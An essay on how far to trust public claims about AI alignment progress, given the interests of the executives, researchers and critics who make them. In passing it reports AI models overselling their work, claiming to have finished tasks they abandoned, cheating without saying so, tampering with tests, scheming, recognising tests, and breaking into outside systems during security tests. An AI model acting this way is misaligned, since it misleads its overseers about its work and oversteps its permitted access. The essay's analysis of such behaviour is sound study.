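# Public claims about AI alignment progress and the interests of those who make them

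## What is claimed about alignment progress, and by whom

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The problem exists because a modern AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. A model first learns to predict vast amounts of human text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it repeatedly attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. But a model can earn a high score without doing what was intended. For example, a model that earns points when its program passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking.

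Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They expect to build much stronger systems, perhaps superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Some of their own staff think a superintelligence with the wrong aims could kill everyone, so the public has good reason to ask whether alignment is on track. Answers come from chief executives, the safety researchers they employ, people who have resigned, and critics who never worked at these companies. All of them have something to gain or lose by the answer. That alone does not make an answer false, and even a critic who owns no shares can be wrong. Whether a speaker has an interest and whether the claim is true therefore need separate evidence.

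### Why the public has to rely on testimony

Researchers have no agreed measure of alignment. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the best measure available in January 2026 was automated auditing, though he called it "very imperfect". An AI model acting as auditor gets a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that only harm to humans can avert. It tries to draw the model under test into misbehaving, and another AI model judges the transcript. Leike reported large gains by this measure within six months of 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than Anthropic's models from May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better again.

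One weakness of testing is that a model can behave well only because it recognises the test. Leike's team found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's best guess was that test awareness has some effect, but a small one compared with the overall progress. He said he could not speak for other companies' models.

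People who use the same models for different work can reach opposite conclusions about how aligned they are. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, draws mostly on experience with Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. On large tasks that are hard to check, the models oversold their work and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very difficult tasks, they quite often cheated without making it clear. This experience differs from Anthropic's published descriptions. Redwood Research attributes part of the gap to unusual usage and part to Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own metrics and internal experience. The remainder "might be caused by commercial incentives to understate issues or other biases". That is a guess, and there is no shared way to measure how large each part is.

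Measurement should also get harder as models improve. As long as a person can read a transcript and see that the model did something wrong, developers have a ground truth, so they can fix the fault and check again. Evan Hubinger points out in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that this stops working once a system does things too complex for its overseers to follow. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, worries about scheming, in which models hide their real aims from the people who test them. If models begin to scheme, he writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), it will be hard "to even measure their alignment, let alone improve it". As of March 2026, he saw no very significant scheming.

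Companies often keep their strongest models internal for some time before anybody else can try them, and some are never released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that such models have become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. A reader can't check either that claim or an executive's assurance that the models are under control.

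### Three different claims

"Alignment is going well" can mean any of these:

- Today's models mostly behave as their developers and users intend.
- Researchers will solve the alignment of superintelligence in time.
- A particular company is acting responsibly.

Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, accepts the claim about today's models but doubts the one about superintelligence, and the two views are consistent. In November 2025 he judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about alignment in the future (a worry he put far more starkly in public in September 2026). He argued that the misbehaviour researchers had found up to then was the easy kind, because models did it openly enough for people to notice. He did respond to good news he thought relevant, cutting his estimate that the initial text-prediction stage alone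 would produce a catastrophically misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%. He worried most about training models to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, such as running a business for profit, since such training rewards gathering resources and power. Developers had done little of this training, so the good behaviour of existing models was little evidence of its effects.

Claims about today's models go out of date quickly. Hubinger and Leike gave their favourable verdicts before the summer of 2026, when models from several companies broke into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's own incidents partly to lax operational security and partly to two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Barak's verdict in March was already guarded.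 He said models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes.

For superintelligence, it matters whether alignment will be solved in time, as well as whether it can be solved. Leike thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable but says it is unsolved. He plans for people to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do the rest. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies will not produce it without regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), believes that developers can build AI safely and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains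 that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is partly fair for the opening of Amodei's essay, which explains why choices affect the size of the risk but not why the available choices should be enough.

Disputes about company conduct rely on other evidence. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed things Anthropic had done that he thought fit poorly with its stated worries. He included its deals for $500 billion of computing power. He also noted that its scaling policy, the published rules that tie further development or release to safety measures, no longer contained unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei replied with a list of choices the company had made for safety despite their disadvantages to it, such as supporting a Californian AI law and adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus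 Anthropic*, reprints the exchange and takes a middle position, arguing that a company can be the best available option and still fall short of what the situation demands. Even if Amodei's list fully answered Calvin's, it would not show whether anyone can align a superintelligence.

Critics also separate the claims. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous essay by CA23 (2026), grants that Anthropic's models are clearly less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's, but calls the company's strategy deeply flawed.

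Claims about alignment progress blur easily because "alignment" covers both today's products and the far-off problem of superintelligence. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes a team that works both on the risks of future models and on designing the persona of its present assistant. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer plex, argues that aligning products is easier to hire for, test and fund, and that it makes money straight away. If so, reports of progress on products will accumulate whether or not there is progress on superintelligence, even if nobody intends to mislead.

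### Who is speaking, and what they have at stake

Company leaders have the largest financial stake in the answer. Anthropic was a $1 trillion public company by the time Nolan (2026) wrote *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Their sense of mission is also at stake. Amodei justifies founding Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the front of the field pulls its rivals towards safer practice, and he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A pessimistic conclusion about superintelligence would therefore mean giving up both the business and his reason for starting it. Leaders may also gain from sounding worried. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei notes that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype and of regulatory capture (bending regulation to suit the company). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave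 Karpf (2026) grants for argument's sake that the concern is genuine, but points out that the call to slow down came from the company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Safety staff inside the companies often hold equity too, and some of it may be meant for charity. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) recalls that when he joined the company, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to donations, as all the co-founders had. Such a pledge removes much of the private gain, but the giver still wants a high share price because it means more money for the causes.

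These researchers also need staff and computing power. Their case for both is presumably strongest when alignment looks serious and tractable, because there is little reason to fund work on a problem that is already solved or hopeless. "Unsolved, but it increasingly looks solvable" fits that description, though an honest researcher would also say it if it were true.

Staff outside the safety teams also speak up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, so leaders and staff do not always disagree.

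People who have left give up a salary and possibly some shares. They may gain an audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports more than 110 million views for the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Former staff may also keep shares, confidentiality duties and friends at the old firm, which give them reasons not to criticize it. People can also leave because they are optimistic about alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work; he thinks current strategies will be enough.

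Outside critics and academics depend on donations, grants and readers, and on reputations tied to their earlier predictions. An advocate who has warned of catastrophe for years would have something to lose by announcing that the danger had passed. Their views differ, though. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) says that Anthropic does not behave as its leaders' own beliefs require. The security experts whom Hall interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* took the same summer's incidents as grounds for tighter oversight, but not for panic. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, became much less worried, which he attributed partly to models turning out more aligned than he had expected.

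People also move between the groups, so a speaker's group can depend on the date. Paul Christiano, who once ran alignment at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026 while warning that superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean a permanent loss of control.

### Four explanations for a link between employer and claim

If people at frontier developers turn out to be more hopeful about alignment than people elsewhere, this could have come about in four different ways.

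Selection means that people who already hold a view choose, or are chosen for, jobs that fit it. Amodei reports that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and someone who thinks the whole enterprise reckless is unlikely to apply. Resignations have a similar effect because they remove some of the most worried employees. If selection is the explanation, the difference in views should appear in what people wrote before they were hired and should not grow afterward.

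An incentive effect occurs when what someone stands to gain or lose changes what they believe or say. The person need not be lying, since they may find welcome evidence more convincing. A telling sign would be a claim that changes with the person's stake while the evidence stays the same. Ideally, the stake would be assigned at random, so that people's existing views could not affect who has it.

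Staff may instead know more, because they have inside information about unreleased models, training methods and incidents that never reached the press. In that case, the link between employer and claim would be a reason to take the claim seriously. A company could test this by giving people with no stake in it the same access and seeing whether they move towards the staff's view.

Last, a speech restriction (a contract, a policy or informal pressure) can leave beliefs alone and change only what reaches the public. If so, the same person should say something different in private, under a promise of anonymity, or after the restriction ends. Huxiu's *AI公司内部加速与减速之争* (2026) reports that Coxon heard his former superiors, executives and senior researchers, voice real fear in private but choose safer words for the media. This is one man's account of other people's conversations. Milder signs of restriction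 are easier to document. Vendrov picked anecdotes that would not breach the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he had signed. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says that he showed his post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, and that he speaks only for himself. Neither disclosure shows that anything was suppressed.

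The explanations can all be true at once, and some observations fit several of them. A researcher who becomes more hopeful after joining a company may be responding to the equity or to internal test results, and comparing their views before and after joining cannot separate the two. The unnamed sources in Mills are just as ambiguous. They would talk only anonymously, which suggests a speech restriction, but they were discussing models that nobody outside can examine, which suggests inside information. A reporter also hears only from people who are willing to talk, so two dozen people out of the thousands who work at OpenAI and Anthropic could be typical of their colleagues or the most frightened among them.

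## How much an interested party's statement should change a listener's mind

A listener can learn from a biased speaker without knowing where the bias comes from. The listener estimates how likely the speaker would be to make the statement if alignment were on track, and how likely if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, the listener multiplies their prior odds that alignment is on track by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a message neutral.

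How much a statement should change a listener's mind depends on the speaker's knowledge as well as honesty. A sincere critic who cannot tell whether alignment is on track would say the same thing either way, so the critic's statement should not change the listener's mind.

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a listener thinks alignment has a 0.30 chance of being on track, or odds of 3 to 7 (about 0.43). A company's safety lead would say "on track" with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.7 if it is not. The ratio of those two probabilities is about 1.29, so hearing the statement raises the listener's odds to 0.55 and the probability to about 0.36. A critic would say "not on track" with probability 0.8 if alignment is on track and 0.98 if it is not.

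| Statement | Probability if on track | Probability if not | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 0.30 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lead: "on track" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.36 |
| Safety lead: "not on track" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Critic: "not on track" | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Critic: "on track" | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.81 |

Neither speaker's usual statement changes the listener's mind much. Hearing both leaves the probability at 0.31, if the two speakers judge independently. The listener already thinks there is a 76% chance that the lead will say "on track", so if hearing it would change their mind a lot, they should have made most of that change beforehand.

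The jump to 0.81 depends heavily on the critic almost never saying "on track" by mistake. If the critic did so with probability 0.10 rather than 0.02, the same statement would move the listener only to 0.46. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well from a handful of critics, so a critic's change of position deserves attention, but its effect on the listener's estimate can't be calculated precisely.

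Bias weakens the lead's assurance, but the assurance still counts in favor of alignment. When the lead's probability of wrongly saying "on track" is 0.7, the assurance raises the listener's probability from 0.30 to 0.36. If the lead's probability were 0.1, the assurance would raise the listener's to 0.79, so the bias removes most of the information. The assurance would count against alignment only if the lead were more likely to give it when things were going badly than when they were going well, as a company in trouble might be.

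### When talk is free

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some number and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender divides the possible numbers into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one. Under some further assumptions, the talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer, in the sense that the receiver does better.

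Suppose alignment progress is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a company wants the public to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Suppose also that both sides mind errors in either direction equally, and large errors disproportionately. The public could not rely on exact reports from the company. If the public believed them, the company would add 0.1, the public would learn to subtract it, and the company would add more.

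The company can still inform the public with two rough messages. It says "badly" if progress is below 0.3 and "well" if it is above, and the public assumes the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. If the truth is 0.2, the company would like the public to believe 0.3. It prefers to say "badly" because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. A critic who wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 below the truth says "badly" of anything under 0.7. Once the gap between the truth and what the speaker wants the public to believe reaches 0.25 in either direction, the speaker's statements carry no information.

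Talk is also uninformative if the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a model of conflict in which every type of sender wants more cooperation from the other side, so the receiver does best to ignore the messages. A company that cared only about its share price would be in this position, as would a campaigner who cared only about donations. Real speakers usually care about other things too. Company staff, for example, would presumably die too if a superintelligence killed humanity, so they have some interest in the public knowing the truth.

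Progress claims depart from the Sobel and Crawford model in several ways:

- The model's receiver knows which way the sender leans and by how much. Company leaders may gain from sounding either confident or worried, so the public may not even know the direction.
- The model's sender knows the true number. Researchers have no agreed measure of alignment.
- The model has one receiver. A company talks to investors, recruits and lawmakers at once, and may want them to believe different things.
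- Some progress claims are checkable, at least when they concern models that outsiders can use.

Repeated dealings could give a speaker reason to be honest, but only if listeners find out whether earlier claims were true. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) assumes that a new situation arises each round and that each side can then see essentially how the other behaved. Claims about today's models come fairly close to meeting these conditions, since developers release new models often and users discover many of their faults. But a claim that researchers will align superintelligence in time may be tested only once.

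People also seem to be more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders revealed more than they would in the most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more. This is some reason not to dismiss interested speakers, though a laboratory game is a weak guide to how people behave with fortunes at stake.

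### What a listener can infer from silence

Another branch of the theory covers speakers who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller can stay silent or say "at least six", but buyers can count the apples afterwards, so lying would not be profitable. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best to disclose everything.

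Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. For a buyer who can take in only some of them, he found an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This version seems closer to a company choosing which test results to feature in an announcement. It also fits a critic compiling a list of failures, except that the critic picks the least favourable results.

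Speakers can be expected to disclose everything only if listeners can check the statements, disclosing costs nothing, and listeners can tell when a speaker is holding something back and infer that it is unfavourable. None of these conditions fully holds for claims about alignment progress. Grossman's example of a claim that is hard to check is a doctor's statement, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". "Best" is too vague to check, and so is "on track". The share of test runs in which a model cheated is much easier to check, at least for someone with access to the runs.

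A company's silence about a test it probably ran should make a listener more pessimistic, but it does not justify assuming the worst. Outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run, and it may have reasons for silence besides bad news, such as not wanting to show attackers how to get round its safeguards.

In practice, listeners tend to infer too little from what is left out. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviews evidence that people pay less attention to missing information than to information in front of them. Film studios don't show a film to critics before release when they are confident that the reviews will be bad. Audiences could work this out, yet such films initially do better than films that critics saw in advance and mostly disliked. Makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off their labels until US law required it, and then their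 sales fell.

Grossman also discusses warranties as a remedy for qualities that buyers cannot check. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down. If the seller offers less than a full warranty, buyers conclude that the seller is trying to mislead them. An AI developer could likewise accept liability if its models broke into other companies' computers. It couldn't offer a meaningful warranty against a superintelligence killing everyone, because nobody would be alive to make a claim.

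### Signals that cost something

A full warranty is persuasive because it costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out the general condition using an example in which some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The less productive applicants must spend twice as much, in money and effort, to get the same education. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a threshold and 1 to everyone else.

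Suppose reaching the threshold costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker *y*/2. Education raises pay by 1, so the less productive worker will study only if *y* is less than 1, and the more productive worker only if *y* is less than 2. Any threshold with *y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if education teaches them nothing useful. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, however, even an arbitrarily small difference in cost is enough to make talk partly informative again.

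Expense alone does not make an act good evidence. A rich company could fund a large safety team because it takes the risks seriously or because it wants to look responsible. Giving outside testers free access is stronger evidence because it is riskier for a company with something to hide. Resigning over safety is evidence of sincerity, and a company's warning about its own product may be too if it really hurts the company, but sincere people can be wrong about alignment.

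In Spence's model, employers also find out later how productive each worker is, and they adjust if education turns out to mean something other than they assumed. The public has no past superintelligences to learn from, so it could misread a signal for years without finding out.

### Ten statements from one employer

Suppose ten safety leads, each with the invented probabilities from the earlier example, all say "on track". If they reached their views independently, the listener should multiply the odds by 1.29 ten times, which raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.84. If all ten are repeating one internal assessment, their statements are a single piece of evidence, and the listener should multiply only once, which raises the probability to 0.36.

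Usually the listener won't know whether the ten statements are independent or repeat one assessment. If they think the two cases equally likely, the statements together should move them to only about 0.42. This is much closer to the figure for one statement than to the figure for ten independent ones, because unanimity suggests a common source. Ten independent leads would all say "on track" only 35% of the time even if it were true, whereas ten people repeating one assessment always agree.

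The same arithmetic applies to critics. Ten independent critics saying "not on track" would lower the listener's probability to 0.05, but ten critics repeating a single analysis would lower it only to 0.26.

Colleagues see the same test results, hold the same kind of shares and answer to the same managers. They may also have got their jobs partly because they share an outlook. Critics with the same funder may have similar things in common, including the essays that first persuaded them. The shared view may still be right. If ten employees have all seen an excellent internal study, their agreement could be strong evidence, but the listener should count the study only once. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* all endorsed a single text, so their number is better evidence of how widely staff share the worry in it than of whether that worry is correct.

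Agreement between people with opposed interests is more useful. Loewenstein and colleagues note that people who learn of an adviser's conflict of interest might seek out a second adviser with a competing interest. In the invented example, the probability falls to 0.10 if the lead and the critic independently say "not on track", and rises to 0.85 if they both say "on track".

### Is it a fallacy to bring up motives?

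Judging a claim by its origin rather than its merits is called the genetic fallacy. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a common version, in which people assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain how the opponent came to hold the mistaken view. Lewis complained that anyone can do this to anyone. In the alignment debate, pessimists can say that optimists want to protect their shares, and optimists can say that pessimists want to protect their donations, but neither accusation shows whether alignment is on track.

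Lewis also gave an example that shows where the objection stops applying. Suppose a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Lewis says you have to work through the sum yourself to find out whether this is wishful thinking, and studying the man's psychology won't help. That is right if you can see the accounts. But if the man keeps them locked away and asks for a loan based on his word, it matters a great deal whether he would say the same thing if he were broke.

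A speaker's motives matter when listeners must rely on testimony, but not when they can check an argument for themselves. Hubinger's argument that training models to pursue long-term goals in the real world rewards gathering power is equally good or bad whoever makes it. His 1–5% estimate of the risk from the text-prediction stage is closer to testimony, because readers cannot retrace all the judgement behind it. Many statements combine the two. If a company argues validly from internal test results that only it has seen, its motives matter to how far listeners should trust the results, but not to whether the reasoning is sound.

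Interested speakers choose which arguments to present. Someone who hears three good arguments from a company and has no time to look for more is much like Milgrom's buyer, who sees only the most favourable data. The company's interest is a reason to ask a critic for the other side before reaching a conclusion, though it does not weaken any of the three arguments. Likewise, someone who has heard from a critic has reason to ask a company.

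## Experiments and funding studies on how interests change judgement

Researchers can measure how much an interest changes people's judgement when they can assign the interest at random, or when later events show who was right. They have done this with lawsuits, drug trials and share tips. Nobody appears to have done it with claims about superintelligence, so the evidence applies to those claims only by analogy.

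### One lawsuit read from two sides

Lawyers who predict how their own cases will end tend to lean towards their own side, but they may have taken those cases because they believed in them. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, avoided this problem by assigning people to sides. They gave pairs of people the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both predicted what a judge who had read the same material awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess, and then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

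Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony. Others read it and made their predictions first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. The pairs who knew their roles while reading settled less often, even though both groups had the same facts and the same money at stake. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, notes that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis accounts for how differently the two sides saw the case. This suggests that biased reading got in the way of agreement. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely similar results.

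Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case to measure the bias and try to remove it. They had 98 business students negotiate in pairs. In the 26 pairs who negotiated as usual, the plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher on average than the defendants did, a large gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. In the other 23 pairs, each person first listed the weaknesses in their own case. The gap in these pairs was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size, and only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who negotiated as usual.

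Warning people about the bias did not work. In earlier research by members of the same team, people who had heard about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. If this carries over to alignment, an executive or campaigner who admits an interest and claims to have allowed for it gives listeners little reassurance. A serious list of the evidence against their own position would be worth more. That advice, however, rests on 49 pairs of students, some of whom may have guessed what the experimenters were hoping for.

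A gap between the two sides' predictions shows that at least one side is biased, but not which one. If a plaintiff predicts $31,000 and a defendant predicts $10,000, an observer needs the judge's award to tell that the defendant made nearly all of the error. When company staff and outside critics read the same evidence and disagree about superintelligence, observers have no such award to check them against.

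### How sincere people come to be biased

The participants in the lawsuit experiments were rewarded for accurate predictions, so they had no reason to exaggerate. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) describe an experiment by Simon and colleagues, who assigned people a role and then asked for their own verdicts on a case. The verdicts tended to favour the assigned role, and people's views of the evidence shifted to match.

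Selective scrutiny could affect how people judge alignment research. A safety lead who gets a bad test result might question whether the scenario was realistic and run the test again, but accept a good result the first time. A critic might dismiss the good result because the model could have recognised the test, but accept the bad one without questioning the scenario. Both doubts are reasonable, but raising them only about unwelcome results introduces bias.

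People can also choose comparisons that suit them. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein surveyed teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania about which other districts they considered comparable to their own in pay negotiations, and found a self-serving bias in their choices. This was not an experiment, and Autor points out that some of the answers may have been bargaining tactics. Claims about alignment progress also depend on the comparison chosen. A developer can compare its new model with last year's, while a critic compares it with what a superintelligence would require, and both comparisons can be accurate but leave opposite impressions.

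The choice of research question may matter most, because it can mislead people even when every answer is correct. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) describe how American tobacco companies set up a council to fund independent research on smoking and health. In 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 published papers. Most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, including basic research on cancer. Much of this was good science, and the companies could present it to juries as evidence of social responsibility.

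### Whether declaring an interest helps

A common remedy for biased advice is to make advisers disclose their conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that listeners generally do not discount biased advice as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict. Disclosure can also make the advice more biased. Advisers have a reason to exaggerate more if they expect listeners to discount what they say, and they may feel entitled to do so once they have disclosed the conflict. The same researchers examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

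Reputation might restrain advisers where disclosure does not. In an experiment in Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers gave clients information about the value of different jars of coins and stood to gain if the clients overvalued a particular jar. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition presumably helps most when clients eventually find out whether the advice was accurate, which is more likely for claims about today's models than for claims about superintelligence.

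The experiments disagree about whether disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the experiments where it does help often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deciding how much to discount a sincere researcher who owns shares is much harder than deciding how to treat a known liar.

Secrecy is still worse, because a listener who doesn't know about an interest can't correct for it at all. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a 2024 article on AI policy for not disclosing the for-profit affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

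### Company money and research findings

In medicine, researchers can compare studies by who paid for them. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) summarises several such comparisons. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that studies with drug company funding tend to produce results that favour the company. Randomised trials were also more likely to report positive outcomes when their principal investigators had financial ties to a company. In nutrition research, studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry funding to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

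These differences could arise even if money changed no scientist's mind. A company may pay mainly for trials it expects to succeed. It may also support scientists whose topics and methods already tend to produce favourable findings, as Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. The published record would then favour the company even if every one of those scientists were honest and unbiased.

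Finance allows a cleaner test, because advice can be compared with later share prices. Michaely and Womack (1999) studied analysts who recommended shares in companies that their own banks had recently taken public. Those shares did worse than shares recommended by analysts at unconnected banks. But selection could explain part of the difference, since a company may choose the bank that already thinks most highly of it.

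### What studies of AI research have measured

In an early study of company money in academic AI research, Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 academics whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company. When they also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, the figure rose to 84%. Among academics with at least one paper on AI ethics, the figures were 58% and 97%, though this group had only 33 people.

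The study documents ties and does not test whether they biased anyone's findings. Its figures do not suggest that companies singled out ethicists for direct funding, since the share was also 58% among faculty working on AI of any kind. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that technology companies intend to influence academia; the tobacco companies' motives came out only through litigation. They also concede that AI's harms are harder to demonstrate than deaths from smoking. They note that Google, in turn, questioned a campaign group's critical research on the grounds that Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google, funded the group.

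Later studies use much larger samples, but they too mostly count ties to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg found that 28% of 58,687 papers on language processing published since 2000 had at least one industry author, rising to more than a third in 2024. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 10% of those published between 2018 and 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Citation counts don't measure whether the papers favour the companies that funded them.

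Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, come closer to measuring an effect on which questions researchers study. They compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, including 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-release testing. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with risks that arise once products are in use, in areas such as misinformation, medical use or copyright.

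The paper counts only partly support the idea that companies avoid embarrassing subjects. After adjusting for shared authorship, companies produced 8 papers on misinformation and universities produced 53, a larger gap than in total output, where universities published more than twice as many papers. But companies produced 24 papers on hallucinations and other errors of accuracy, against the universities' 28, so relative to output they studied this fault of their own products more often than academics did. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy centred on existential risk. Staff may have held that philosophy before they were hired, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of money.

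Companies also choose which results to report. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored reports on bias, privacy, environmental impact and similar topics from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to interpret the result). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, because a developer's report scored zero on any topic it omitted, whereas the study included outside evaluations because they covered one of the topics. Company and non-profit developers both averaged 0.56 in the reports they published at release, so a profit motive can't be the whole explanation. But one interviewee said that companies leave out their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The scores measure how detailed a report is, not whether it is slanted, and the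 study excludes the safety tests that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run with developers.

The most useful model for a study of AI safety comes from research on social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They found that 49% had an author with a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could have identified a tie from only 20% of the papers. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and sparse in research on how the platforms work. This pattern could arise because company support draws scientists' attention from products to users or, as the researchers say, because companies support scientists who already prefer to study users.

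None of these studies directly measures bias in progress claims. No known study compares company-funded with independent AI safety findings to see whether the company-funded ones are more favourable, though people interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality of industry research. One interviewee also suspected that AI safety researchers are prejudiced against work from traditional academia.

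Researchers could adapt the lawsuit experiment to fill part of the gap. They could give safety staff identical transcripts from an unnamed model, tell a random half that their employer had built it and the rest that a rival had, and compare the two groups' verdicts. They could do the same with critics, varying whether they are told that the transcripts came from a company they had attacked. This would measure selective scrutiny of today's models, but it wouldn't show who is right about superintelligence.

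### How far the analogy holds

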